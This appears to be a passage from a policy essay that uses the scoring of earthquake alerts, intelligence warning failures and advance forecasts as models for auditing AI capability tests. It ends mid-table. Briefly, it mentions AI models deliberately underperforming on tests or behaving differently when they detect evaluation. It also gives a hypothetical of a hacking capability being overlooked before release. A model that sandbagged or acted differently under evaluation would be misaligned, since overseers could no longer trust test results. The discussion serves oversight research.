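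The results were much worse for the people in most danger. Of the sites where a shallow crustal earthquake caused shaking of intensity 8 or more, fewer than 20 percent could have received an alert in time. Results were better for very large offshore earthquakes, in which many of the worst-shaken sites could have received a timely alert.

The largest shallow crustal earthquake in the data had a magnitude of only 7.0, so the 20 percent figure may be too pessimistic for very long ruptures. The first Türkiye earthquake ruptured more than 300 kilometres of fault, and some of the worst shaking occurred far from where it began. In the replay by Marcou and colleagues, the cities of Antakya and Malatya, near opposite ends of the rupture, would have had about 35 and 40 seconds of warning. However, this is a single earthquake that happened to start among closely spaced sensors.

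### How much a lower threshold helps

Marcou and colleagues also simulated three alert thresholds for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake.

| Alert threshold | Warning in Antakya (intensity 9 or more) | People at intensity 7 who get no alert | People at intensity 5 who get no alert | Longest warning anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity 5 | None | 52 percent | All | Not given |
| Intensity 4 | About 35 seconds | Almost none | Over 80 percent | About 50 seconds |
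| Intensity 3 | About 35 seconds | Almost none | Almost none | About 110 seconds |

EPIC underestimates very large earthquakes because it uses so little data from each station. Its estimate peaked at magnitude 6.7, so the area where it predicted intensity 5 never reached Antakya. Lowering the alert threshold to 4 made up for this error. Lowering it again to 3 did not further help people who experienced very strong shaking, although it alerted many who experienced moderate shaking. Lowering the threshold saves lives only up to a point, and finding that point requires scoring the alerts at several settings.

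*Optimizing earthquake early warning alert distance strategies* (Saunders, Aagaard and colleagues, 2020) examines a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in California that caused at least light shaking for 5 million people. Alerting 95 percent of them would also have meant alerting 14 million people who did not need to act, so about three in four alerts would have been unnecessary.

Better estimates of magnitude would not remove all the false alarms. Minson and colleagues found in 2019 that correct alerts are not expected to be the most common outcome even when the system has the magnitude and location right, because shaking varies so much from place to place. According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, someone who wants an excellent chance of a warning before the kind of earthquake that happens twice a decade should expect about four false warnings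 in that decade. Minson called this a minor drawback.

### Japan in 2011

The Japan Meteorological Agency has sent public earthquake warnings since October 2007. It scores its forecasts by the share of districts where the predicted intensity was within one step of the recorded intensity on Japan's scale, excluding districts where both were low. Kodera, Hayashimoto and colleagues report in *Developments of the Nationwide Earthquake Early Warning System in Japan* that the score was about 80 percent up to March 2010. It fell to 28 percent over the next year because of the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake on 11 March 2011 and the many earthquakes that followed.

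The system warned the Tohoku region, nearest the source, before the S waves arrived. But it treated the earthquake as a single point instead of a long rupture, and its magnitude estimate levelled off near 8. It therefore predicted too little shaking for the Kanto region around Tokyo, about 300 kilometres away. It also missed several large aftershocks because their first waves were lost in the shaking from earlier ones. When several small aftershocks happened at once, it sometimes put them in the wrong place and predicted far too much shaking.

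The agency spent most of the next decade fixing the warning system. In December 2016 it introduced a program that better distinguished simultaneous earthquakes. In March 2018 it added another, which forecasts the shaking at a site from what instruments within 30 kilometres are already recording. In simulations, the second program did not underpredict the Tohoku shaking, but it gives limited lead time because it has to wait for strong shaking to arrive nearby. New seabed sensors also sped up the first report. For half of the earthquakes near two offshore trenches, it now came within 21.8 seconds, 3.9 seconds sooner than before.

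The system still made errors. In July 2020 it placed a magnitude 6.0 earthquake about 440 kilometres too far north and estimated its magnitude at 7.3. The public received a warning, but nobody felt any shaking. In response, the agency stopped using instruments more than 700 kilometres from the estimated source to calculate magnitude.

The agency's score up to 2010 was calculated honestly from many earthquakes, but few if any of them resembled Tohoku. As in Bova and colleagues' simulation of AI tests, good results at lower levels did not carry over to a higher one. The score also measured only accuracy, so a perfect forecast would have raised it even if it arrived after the shaking.

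### Los Angeles in 2019

On 4 and 5 July 2019, earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, about 200 kilometres north of Los Angeles. The city's ShakeAlertLA app, then the only way for the public to get ShakeAlert's warnings, sent no alert for either. Many people in Los Angeles had felt the shaking and were angry.

ShakeAlert itself had worked quickly. The public record that ShakeAlert (2019) keeps of each alert shows that it issued one for the first earthquake after 6.9 seconds. This would have given no warning in Ridgecrest, 17 kilometres from the source, but about 48 seconds in Los Angeles. (Those times match S waves travelling at 3.5 kilometres a second, with nothing subtracted for delivery to a phone.)

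The app sent no alert because the forecast intensity for Los Angeles County was below its threshold of 4. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs ShakeAlert, said the same day that the app had "performed as designed" (CBS News, *'We Hear You'*, 2019). Officials were still saying this about both earthquakes in August, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A.'s ShakeAlert App Lower Standards for Quakes* (2019).

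It was true of only the first. For *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Performance During the 2019 Ridgecrest Earthquake Sequence*, Chung, Meier and colleagues (2020) went through the system's log files and replayed the data. They found that the magnitude 7.1 earthquake shook Los Angeles County enough to warrant an alert, but the system underestimated its magnitude by 0.8. They found this error by comparing the forecast with the recorded shaking, and would have missed it if they had checked only whether the app followed its rules.

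Officials had lowered the alert thresholds before this study came out, reducing the minimum magnitude from 5.0 to 4.5. The Los Angeles Times article *2 quakes in 2 days, no warning from ShakeAlertLA* (2019) reported that the app would now warn of "weak" shaking. Courthouse News reported that users could expect five times as many notifications of light earthquakes.

Chung and colleagues traced the magnitude underestimate to several software and hardware problems, which they said future versions would address. Stubailo, Alvarez and colleagues (2021) found in *Latency of waveform data delivery from the Southern California Seismic Network* that some stations' data had also arrived tens or hundreds of seconds late, and the network's operators began moving those stations to better links. Even with the magnitude underestimated, an alert threshold of intensity 2.5 could have given timely warnings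 to a large fraction of the affected sites in southern California. A safety buffer in AI testing is meant to compensate for underestimates in the same way.

### How Google's failure in Türkiye became public

Google's warning system uses the motion sensors in Android phones. When many stationary phones in one area start to shake, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude and send one of two alerts. "Be Aware" is for light shaking and does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb mode. "Take Action" is for stronger shaking and fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even on a silenced phone. The first Türkiye earthquake struck at 4.17 in the morning, so only a Take Action alert would have been useful to most people.

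Months later, BBC reporters spoke to hundreds of people in three cities in the earthquake zone. None had received a warning before the first earthquake, according to PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*. Google said it had sent its alert to millions of people before that earthquake. Micah Berman, who led the product, told the BBC, "We are confident that this system fired and sent alerts," but bne IntelliNews reported that the company gave no evidence of how widely people had received them. That September, a Google spokesperson told National Geographic that the system had sent alerts for both major earthquakes.

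Stogaitis and colleagues published figures on Google's alerts in *Science* in July 2025, more than two years after the earthquakes in Turkey. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reported that Google's system had estimated the first earthquake, of magnitude 7.8, at between 4.5 and 4.9. The system sent 469 Take Action alerts for it, although 10 million people could have received one with up to 35 seconds of warning. Half a million people got a quieter alert. For the second earthquake, the system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million quieter alerts.

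The statement that the system had sent alerts was therefore true, but it was almost no help in judging whether the system had worked. The claim about millions of alerts before the first earthquake, at least as PreventionWeb summarised it, doesn't match Google's own later figures.

Google changed its algorithm and reran the simulation of the first earthquake, which this time produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. That is a large improvement, but the engineers already knew the right answer, so the rerun is weak evidence about the next great earthquake. In a blog post that same month, *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Stogaitis (2025) reported that the median error in the system's first magnitude estimate had fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. The median error can be this low even if the system is wrong by about three units on the deadliest earthquake.

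The Earthquake Network, a smaller phone network with about 33,000 app users in Türkiye at the time, sent its alert 12.8 seconds after the first earthquake began. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) compared that time with recordings from the Turkish government's instruments and found that users who got the app's strong-shaking alert had up to 58 seconds before the shaking became strong. The paper also reports failures. Users in Antakya had about a minute's notice, but only of moderate shaking. The app missed the second earthquake because its Turkish users had jumped to 225,000 within hours and overloaded its servers.

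For both networks, outsiders could find out exactly when the shaking arrived. But they couldn't compare those times with Google's alerts, because Google held the record of which alerts had gone out, when and to whom. Reporters had to go door to door and ask people about the alerts instead.

Google has since published good results for one earthquake. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 percent true positives and 99 percent precision for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off Türkiye in April 2025, when the system alerted more than 16 million users. Google chose the earthquake and held the logs, though the results may well be right. When the BBC asked how the system had performed in that year's Myanmar earthquake, Google had not replied by the time the BBC published its article.

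### Nevada in 2025

False alarms are harder to conceal. Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. A USGS geophysicist said that morning that there had been no earthquake. The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025) reported that California lawmakers wanted an explanation.

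USGS published an explanation of the false alert 40 days later, in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). According to USGS, the system had misread data from five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of the same faulty communications with Reno, a fourth was broken, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a city. USGS said it was changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

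Requiring several stations to agree protects against a single faulty instrument, but it works much less well when one fault affects three stations. Similarly, AI tests that share weak elicitation can fail together.

ShakeAlert (2025) also lists the false alert in its public record, with the earthquake's true location and time marked "not available". An outsider can therefore start a count of ShakeAlert's false alarms from the operator's own list.

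### Which AI tests could be scored this way

The closest match in AI is a large set of programming or hacking tasks that a computer can grade. New models come out often, each one attempts hundreds of tasks, and outsiders can run the same tasks once a model is on sale. Each task corresponds to a town in the earthquake case. Before a new model finishes training, the developer lists the tasks it expects the model to solve, and an independent laboratory later tests which tasks the model can solve.

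Suppose the developer's current model can't do 200 tasks, and the developer flags 60 of them. The laboratory finds that the new model solves 50 of the 200, including 45 that were flagged. The hit rate is 90 percent, with 5 misses, and 15 of the 60 flags (25 percent) were false alarms. To score lead time as well, the laboratory would need to date each success using checkpoints saved during training.

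This would still be weaker evidence than an earthquake score, because the laboratory's result depends on how hard it tries to elicit the model's capabilities, while a seismometer's reading doesn't depend on anyone's effort. The 200 results would also tend to be right or wrong together, as Japan's district forecasts were in March 2011. A developer would need to repeat the exercise over many models before its hit rate meant much, and even then most of those models would probably be only modest improvements on the one before.

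Tests of whether a model helps people with biology are much further from this standard. Each trial needs dozens of participants and may take weeks, so there will never be hundreds of trials. The trials also measure performance on a harmless substitute for the real task. Everybody hopes that the event itself, an attack that succeeds because of a model's help, will never happen, so there may never be any data on it.

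Automated AI research is also a poor fit for alert-by-alert scoring. Each company would cross that threshold once, perhaps over many months, and the company itself would have the best measurements of its pace. In tests for deliberate underperformance, a model may behave differently when it detects the test, a problem seismologists don't have with faults. For dangers like these, outsiders may have to learn what they can by studying one failure closely.

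## Official inquiries into intelligence surprises

Governments have studied their own failures to foresee attacks more closely than most other failed warnings. After the worst of these failures, official investigators have read the secret files and questioned the people responsible for warning of an attack. In at least one case, those people had promised a specific amount of notice.

Analysts who watch for an attack work from a list of indicators, which are things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as cancelling leave, calling up reservists, moving ammunition forward and setting up field headquarters. Armies also do most of these things for exercises, so analysts compare the whole pattern with what is normal. Leaders want a stated amount of notice because few countries keep their whole army ready to fight. Reservists have to leave their jobs, collect equipment and travel to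 the front, and mobilisation plans have to assume they will have time to do so.

### Israel's 48 hours

Israel relied heavily on reservists in 1973. Its director of military intelligence, Major General Eliyahu Zeira, had assured the army that he could warn of an all-out attack in time for an orderly call-up. Historians usually put the promised notice at about 48 hours. The army based its defence plans firmly on this promise. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, found "no grounds" for such an absolute promise.

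Zeira's analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. This assumption was known as "the conception". They believed Egypt still lacked that air power, so they concluded that its troops could not be preparing for war. But the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had settled for a limited war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles. Because the analysts relied on an outdated assumption, they dismissed repeated signs that Egypt and Syria were preparing to attack.

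Brookings' *Enigma* describes how King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a meeting near Tel Aviv on 25 September and warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack. The forces on both fronts grew to an unprecedented size, but the analysts decided that Syria was preparing to defend itself and that Egypt was holding an exercise. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that superiors reprimanded an intelligence officer who warned that Syria would attack. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* quotes Zeira's later testimony that an officer seeing such a build-up for the fourth time takes it as "data of a drill". His staff first began to doubt this view on Friday 5 October, the day before the attack, but their written assessment still gave war a "low probability".

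| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Zeira reports that war will begin that day | 6 October, about 4.30 a.m. |
| Attack expected | 6 October, 6 p.m. |
| Attack begins | 6 October, about 2 p.m. |
| Israel fully mobilised | 9 October |

The Israeli army thought it had 13.5 hours' warning but got 9.5, about a fifth of the 48 hours Zeira had promised. *The Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War of 1973* (Spinder, 2016) gives a date for full mobilisation that makes the usable lead time roughly minus three days, meaning that the army was not fully mobilised until about three days after the war began. Mobilisation took nearly three days at the very least, so even 48 hours' notice would probably have been too short to get the whole army ready, though many more reservists would have been at the front when the fighting started.

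The commission also faulted the army's planning and its chief of staff, David Elazar. Because the army trusted that it would be warned, it had never worked out a detailed plan for its regular troops to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts by themselves. The commission found that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week and a large one by Friday morning, even without knowing the enemy's intentions. An AI developer takes the same risk if it delays work on safeguards because it trusts its tests to give enough warning.

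Meir's cabinet ordered the inquiry on 18 November 1973, and the interim report came out on 1 April 1974. In all, the commission held 140 sessions and heard 58 witnesses, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. It recommended removing Zeira, three other intelligence officers and Elazar, but found that the defence minister had acted reasonably on the advice he received. Many Israelis thought this unfair, according to the headline of JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report; Many See Elazar As Scapegoat*.

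### The American post-mortem

American analysts also failed to anticipate the 1973 war. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, they thought the Arab armies were too weak to attack, and did not explore whether Arab leaders might risk losing a war for political gain. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* describes an intern who briefed the CIA on 4 October and found her conclusions met with scepticism. That afternoon, the agencies' joint Watch Report indicated they did not expect war.

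In October 1973, the director of central intelligence, William Colby, set up a post-mortem on intelligence before the Arab-Israeli War and asked that working-level analysts be available for interview (Colby 1973). His staff finished a preliminary report on 20 December. On its opening page, they called the available information "plentiful and ominous" (CIA 2012). They judged the analysts' conclusions "simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong, as quoted in Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*.

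The American inquiry finished sooner than the Agranat Commission, but the agencies were investigating themselves, and the public could not read the result until 2009. The two inquiries support each other on the main point, that analysts in both countries had plenty of evidence but misread it because they were asking whether the Arabs could win. The analysts' agreement before the war was therefore weak evidence that they were right.

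### Warning times worked out before any war

Both inquiries came after the damage. During the Cold War, American agencies also assessed in advance what warning they could expect of an attack. *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (1961) covered a Soviet attack on the United States. From 1978, the agencies issued a series of secret estimates of how much warning NATO would get of an attack by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

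In the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (1978), the agencies began by defining warning as a judgment, clearly conveyed to leaders, that the Pact was taking steps that would enable it to go to war soon and that war had become more likely. They did not promise to say when, where or whether an attack would come.

The agencies then calculated the warning time for attacks of different sizes, measured in "fronts", wartime groupings of roughly 20 divisions each. A two-front attack would take the Pact about four days to prepare. The agencies expected to recognise the preparations within a day, which left three days of warning. A bigger attack would take longer to prepare and so give more warning. CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984) revised these figures, and a September 1989 update by the CIA and its partner agencies revised them again.

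| Attack | 1978 | 1984 | 1989, if the Pact trained its reservists first | 1989, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a standing start | Under a day, perhaps none | Under a day, perhaps none | Not given | Not given |
| Two fronts | 3 days or more | 4 days or more | Not given | Not given |
| Three fronts | 7 days or more | 7 days or more | 2 to 3 weeks | At least 1 week |
| Five fronts or more | About 12 days | About 13 days | 4 to 5 weeks | At least 2 weeks |

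The warning time for the largest attack appears to have more than doubled between 1984 and 1989. The agencies attributed this to stronger NATO forces, changes in Soviet readiness and a better understanding of how the Soviets would prepare. But the 1984 figures left out time for training newly mobilised troops, and without that time the 1989 figures are close to the old ones. Most of the extra warning therefore depended on the Pact choosing to train first. The agencies thought it would, because attacking with untrained reservists was risky. They also expected the Pact's announced force cuts to add about two weeks to the warning of the most likely attack, if the Pact completed them and NATO made none. The National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (April 1990) judged that Moscow could not rely on its allies' forces.

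The 1984 estimate also identified a "troubling inconsistency" in the earlier work. Analysts had expected any war to follow a long crisis in which the Pact would gradually ready its forces, yet they had always calculated warning time as if the Pact would start from a peacetime footing. Forces that were already half prepared could attack with much less final notice, though NATO would by then have had some earlier, vaguer warnings. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it quoted the full width of its safety buffer when its current model was already halfway across it.

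The text included the agencies' disagreements. In 1978, US Army intelligence thought the Warsaw Pact would most likely attack after four to eight days of preparation, while every other agency, using the same data, expected at least eight. Readers could see which assumption the warning time depended on.

Nobody found out whether the figures were right, because the attack never came. The agencies admitted in 1984 that they had never seen the Pact make preparations on that scale. They reasoned from exercises and Soviet interventions in other countries, and that record was mixed. In 1979 they issued two alerts that the Soviet Union might be willing to send troops into Afghanistan, but in their third, on 25 December, they reported that the invasion had probably begun.

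An AI developer could still publish a table like this one. It might give one warning time for steady growth in computing power, another for a new training method, and a third, which might well be zero, for a prompting technique that outsiders discover after release. Outsiders could then see which routes to danger the developer had no warning time for, although the table would not prove that the warnings would come.

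### The attack of 7 October 2023

Israeli intelligence officers studied the Agranat report for decades. Fifty years and a day after the 1973 attack, Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza and killed more than 1,200 people.

In February 2025, the Israeli army published the main results of its own inquiries into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. More than a year before the attack, the army had obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault, known in Israel as "Jericho Wall", but its analysts had judged the plan unrealistic. They believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm. The night before the attack, officers noticed several suspicious signs, including Israeli SIM cards switching on in Gaza, but senior commanders did not conclude that an attack was imminent.

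In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) sees the same patterns in the October 7th failures as in 1973: groupthink, contempt for the enemy, and more confidence in technology than in understanding the other side's culture. Roni Numa, a retired general who investigated the October 7th failures, also blamed reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

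The army had not prepared for a missed warning either. Ben Kimon (2026), in *IDF probe*, reports on a ten-month inquiry into the fighting at Paga, a border post where 18 people died. The troops there had never drilled for a large-scale assault and lacked equipment and prepared defences. The Agranat Commission had criticised a similar gap in the army's plans half a century earlier.

These findings come mostly from the Israeli army's investigations of itself. Its admissions are fairly credible, since it had little reason to invent them, but in November 2025 a panel led by another retired general, Sami Turgeman, judged some of the inquiries inadequate. The army also has no authority to investigate the government, though a state commission could. Dana Blander explains in The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7* that the government sets such a commission's mandate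 but the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members. Benjamin Netanyahu's government first argued that an inquiry had to wait until the war ended, and later that the public would not trust members chosen this way.

Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reported that by October 2026 critics feared the delay in creating a commission was making lost evidence and confused testimony more likely. The army's former chief, Herzi Halevi, who called the attack a preventable failure, also wanted a commission (The Jerusalem Post, *Former IDF chief*). After an election, parliament took a first step towards creating one in November 2026 (Al-Monitor, *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*, 2026). Meir's government had set up its inquiry within a month of the end of the fighting in 1973.

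### Ukraine in 2022

By 3 December 2021, American officials were telling reporters that Russia was planning an offensive against Ukraine with as many as 175,000 troops, possibly early in the new year. The full-scale invasion began on 24 February 2022, 83 days after that public warning.

Many of the people who received the warning did not believe it. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine the previous spring without invading, and some Europeans remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Like the analysts of 1973, the French services saw the build-up but doubted that a sensible leader would attack.

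Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gave another reason for caution when he told *The Washington Post* that August that preparing the public for war months earlier would have cost the economy about $7 billion a month. His government ordered general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion, so the 83 days provided no usable lead time for that measure.

Others did use the warning time. Britain started flying anti-tank weapons to Ukraine in January, and Ukrainian commanders moved aircraft and air defences shortly before the first missiles hit. Many American officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. An inquiry limited to whether the warning was early and correct would count Ukraine as a success and miss most of what went wrong.

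### Can anyone prevent such failures?

Roberta Wohlstetter framed this debate in her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. She argued that American officials had received many signals of a Japanese attack, but that these were mixed with "noise", or information that was irrelevant or suggested something else. The signals became obvious only after the attack.

Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, busy leaders tend to stick to their existing beliefs, and every remedy has drawbacks. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms and people stop reacting. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual.

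Israel's experience offers some support for Betts. After 1973 it strengthened other bodies that could challenge military intelligence and set up a devil's advocate unit inside the army. Neither reform prevented the surprise of 2023, though nobody knows how many smaller surprises they prevented.

Other researchers blame faults that people could have corrected. The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph has argued that Zeira had secret listening devices in Egypt for such a crisis, did not switch them on when it mattered, and let his superiors believe they were working. The Agranat Commission's public text is vaguer, but it criticised him for not using additional measures that might have produced important information. Noise in the available evidence does not excuse a failure to collect more. The equivalent in AI would be a team that reported a low score without trying a stronger elicitation method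 it had available.

Members of an inquiry already know what happened, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible endings. People who were told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

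Inquiries also look mainly at failures. According to Zeira, the build-up of October 1973 was the fourth of its kind, and the first three had ended without war. A rule of mobilising at every build-up would have been right one time in four. Given Israel's losses in the war, it might still have been a good rule, but nobody can judge that from the events of October alone. To correct for the focus on failures, Erik Dahl compared surprise attacks with attacks that officials had stopped, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He found that success depended on specific warnings about a particular plot or attack, and on leaders willing to listen.

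Politics can also distort an inquiry's conclusions. Avi Shlaim observed in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976) that a nation caught unprepared often looks for scapegoats and finds them in its intelligence services. Even the Agranat Commission seems to have worried about this, since its second report urged restraint, according to JTA's *Second Agranat Committee Report Cautions Against Too Much Criticism of Army Intelligence*.

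Betts is probably right that no reform will end surprise, but that does not excuse every failure. An inquiry can reliably find that a plan did not exist or that a device was off, because those facts do not depend on how things turned out. Its findings about what the analysts should have concluded are less reliable. One could test such findings by giving new analysts the files from all four build-ups, with the dates and outcomes removed, and seeing whether they pick out the one from October.

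### Warnings that prevent their own event

A good warning may look like a false alarm because people acted on it. In the spring of 1973, David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, raised the army's readiness in case Egypt attacked, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came, which strengthened Zeira's reputation shortly before he misjudged the risk of war that October. It didn't prove him right about the spring, though, because the preparations may have helped deter Egypt.

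The same doubt applies to Poland. American agencies issued four formal alerts in 1980 and another in April 1981 about a possible Soviet intervention there. President Carter warned Moscow publicly in December 1980, and Soviet troops never invaded. The Soviet leaders may have been deterred, or they may never have decided to invade. Scoring the alerts only by whether an invasion happened would count all five as errors.

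The 1978 definition of warning partly solves this problem because it concerned the steps an enemy was taking, which investigators can often confirm even if no attack follows. The alert of 2 December 1980 stated that Soviet forces were getting ready to intervene, and that they might not yet have orders to do so. Historians can check whether the forces were getting ready without knowing whether they would have intervened.

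AI developers face the same problem whenever they stop training because of a flag. The model never reaches the danger threshold, so the flag looks premature. But unlike an intelligence agency, a developer can keep the stopped model and later train a copy a little further under tight security, to see how soon the original would have crossed the threshold. This carries its own risks and may not be worth doing for the most dangerous abilities.

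### What an inquiry into an AI near-miss would need

An inquiry can begin before anyone is hurt. The US president's intelligence advisory board, PFIAB, investigated the "war scare" of 1983, when Soviet leaders apparently feared a sudden nuclear attack by NATO. Its members listed signs of this fear, including more aircraft ready to carry nuclear weapons and an urgent order to KGB officers to look for indicators of Western preparations. They read hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and concluded that US intelligence had not taken seriously enough the possibility that the scare was real. The board did not report until 1990, and its findings were not made public until 2015.

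For AI, a near-miss might be a model that its developer finds, after release, was above a danger threshold, though nobody misused it. Suppose a company releases a model on 3 March and discovers in June that it is much better at hacking than the tests had shown. The published test report contains a low score and nothing suspicious. The company's internal messages show that on 10 February an engineer saw the score jump with a new tool, and that her manager told her to keep to the standard settings. The company could have identified the danger 21 days before release. Outside tests could have revealed the ability, but only the messages could show that someone had noticed it and why the company did not act.

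Investigators could obtain such messages only if they had the legal power to demand them and the company had kept them. Many workplace chat systems delete old messages automatically, so a duty to preserve records should start as soon as a model enters testing. It should cover draft reports, raw scores and checkpoints as well as messages. For the Astra model, for example, such records could show when OpenAI's staff first suspected that it had a Critical hacking ability, which can't be determined from the dates of OpenAI's two announcements.

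The investigators would also have to question the people who ran the tests, as Colby's staff did in 1973. Those people will say more if they won't lose their jobs for answering honestly. For this reason, air accident investigators separate finding the cause from assigning blame. The Agranat Commission did both, and people have argued ever since about whom it should have dismissed.

Someone other than the developer should choose the investigators and decide when an inquiry starts. Outside reviews of AI developers have generally depended on the developer's consent, and a developer is least likely to consent when the findings would embarrass it. A rule written in advance could require an inquiry whenever a developer reclassifies a released model as above a danger threshold, or finishes a model's safeguards after the model has reached one. The inquiry should have a deadline and publish its findings,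 leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Finally, the investigators should also review some files in which nothing seems to have gone wrong. The manager's reply in February looks less careless if engineers report odd jumps in score before half of all releases and most of the jumps turn out to be harmless, but much worse if such reports are rare.

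## Scoring forecasts recorded in advance

Hindsight cannot distort a forecast that someone wrote down before the event. To be worth scoring, the forecast must name an event, a period of time, a probability and a judge, as in "There is a 70 percent chance that one of our models will solve at least 60 percent of these tasks by 30 June, as measured by this laboratory." If there is no deadline, the forecaster can wait until the event happens. A forecast that says only that the event "may" happen is right whatever the outcome, and if no judge is named, forecasters can decide for themselves whether they were right.

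The usual way to score a forecast recorded in advance is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
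| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. But when events are rare, a useless forecaster can also get a good score. If a developer crosses one danger threshold in 20 quarters, someone who said "0 percent" every quarter would score 0.05 despite missing the crossing.

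### The earthquake that came 11 years late

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas fault at Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap was about 22 years. In 1985, the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast another one within five years of 1988. A national panel of experts endorsed the forecast, and the US Geological Survey told the state that an earthquake was highly likely by 1993. People usually quote the probability as 95 percent.

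Researchers surrounded the fault with instruments, hoping to record whatever happened just before the earthquake. They had some reason for hope, because the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had each come 17 minutes after a magnitude 5 foreshock.

The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. CISN's *Comparison with the forecast* credits the forecast with the right place and size, since a magnitude 6.0 earthquake ruptured the same stretch of fault, but concludes that the timing "clearly failed". The rupture also ran in the opposite direction from the previous three ruptures, and the instruments recorded no foreshocks, even tiny ones. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) reports no other obvious precursors and concludes that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

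The forecasters had chosen a narrow window because they treated the 1934 earthquake as an exception. It came only 12 years after the one before it, so they supposed that a smaller earthquake nearby had set it off early and that the 1966 earthquake had put the fault back on schedule. The 2004 earthquake was not late according to later calculations, which allow for much more irregular gaps between earthquakes.

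A less confident forecast would have scored much better. Someone who knew only the 22-year average, and assumed that earthquakes strike at random, would have given a 34 percent chance of at least one in the nine years from 1985 to 1993. Since none came, that forecast would have scored 0.11, compared with 0.90 for a forecast of 95 percent.

Some seismologists thought the forecast was too loose to count as a prediction. According to *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, an earthquake matching the forecast's general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. The paper also criticizes later versions of the underlying theory for having more adjustable parts, which makes them harder to prove wrong. Still, because the forecast had a deadline, everyone could agree in 1994 that it had failed.

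### Taking the scoring away from the forecasters

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that began in 2007, scores forecasts independently of the researchers who produce them. Researchers submit the code for a forecasting model to one of the project's testing centres. The centre runs every model on the same earthquake records, stores its forecast for each square of a map, and then compares the forecasts with the earthquakes that follow. Nobody can adjust a model after seeing the results or withdraw forecasts that went badly.

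The project grew out of a five-year competition in California, in which 31 earthquakes of roughly magnitude 5 or more struck the test region between 2006 and 2010. The winning model was based mostly on the assumption that larger earthquakes would happen where small ones already had. Google Flu Trends failed to beat a similarly simple baseline, and an AI developer's forecasts should be tested against one too.

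Some warnings are alarms with no probability attached. Seismologists often score these on a Molchan diagram. The horizontal axis shows the share of time the alarm was on, and the vertical axis shows the share of events it missed. An alarm switched on at random 20 percent of the time will miss about 80 percent of events, so random alarms fall along a diagonal from the top left, where the alarm is never on and misses every event, to the bottom right, where it is always on and misses none. A useful alarm falls well below that line.

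Here are four invented alarms, each tested on the same five years, in which four events took place.

| Alarm | Months on, out of 60 | Share of time | Events missed | Misses expected from guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
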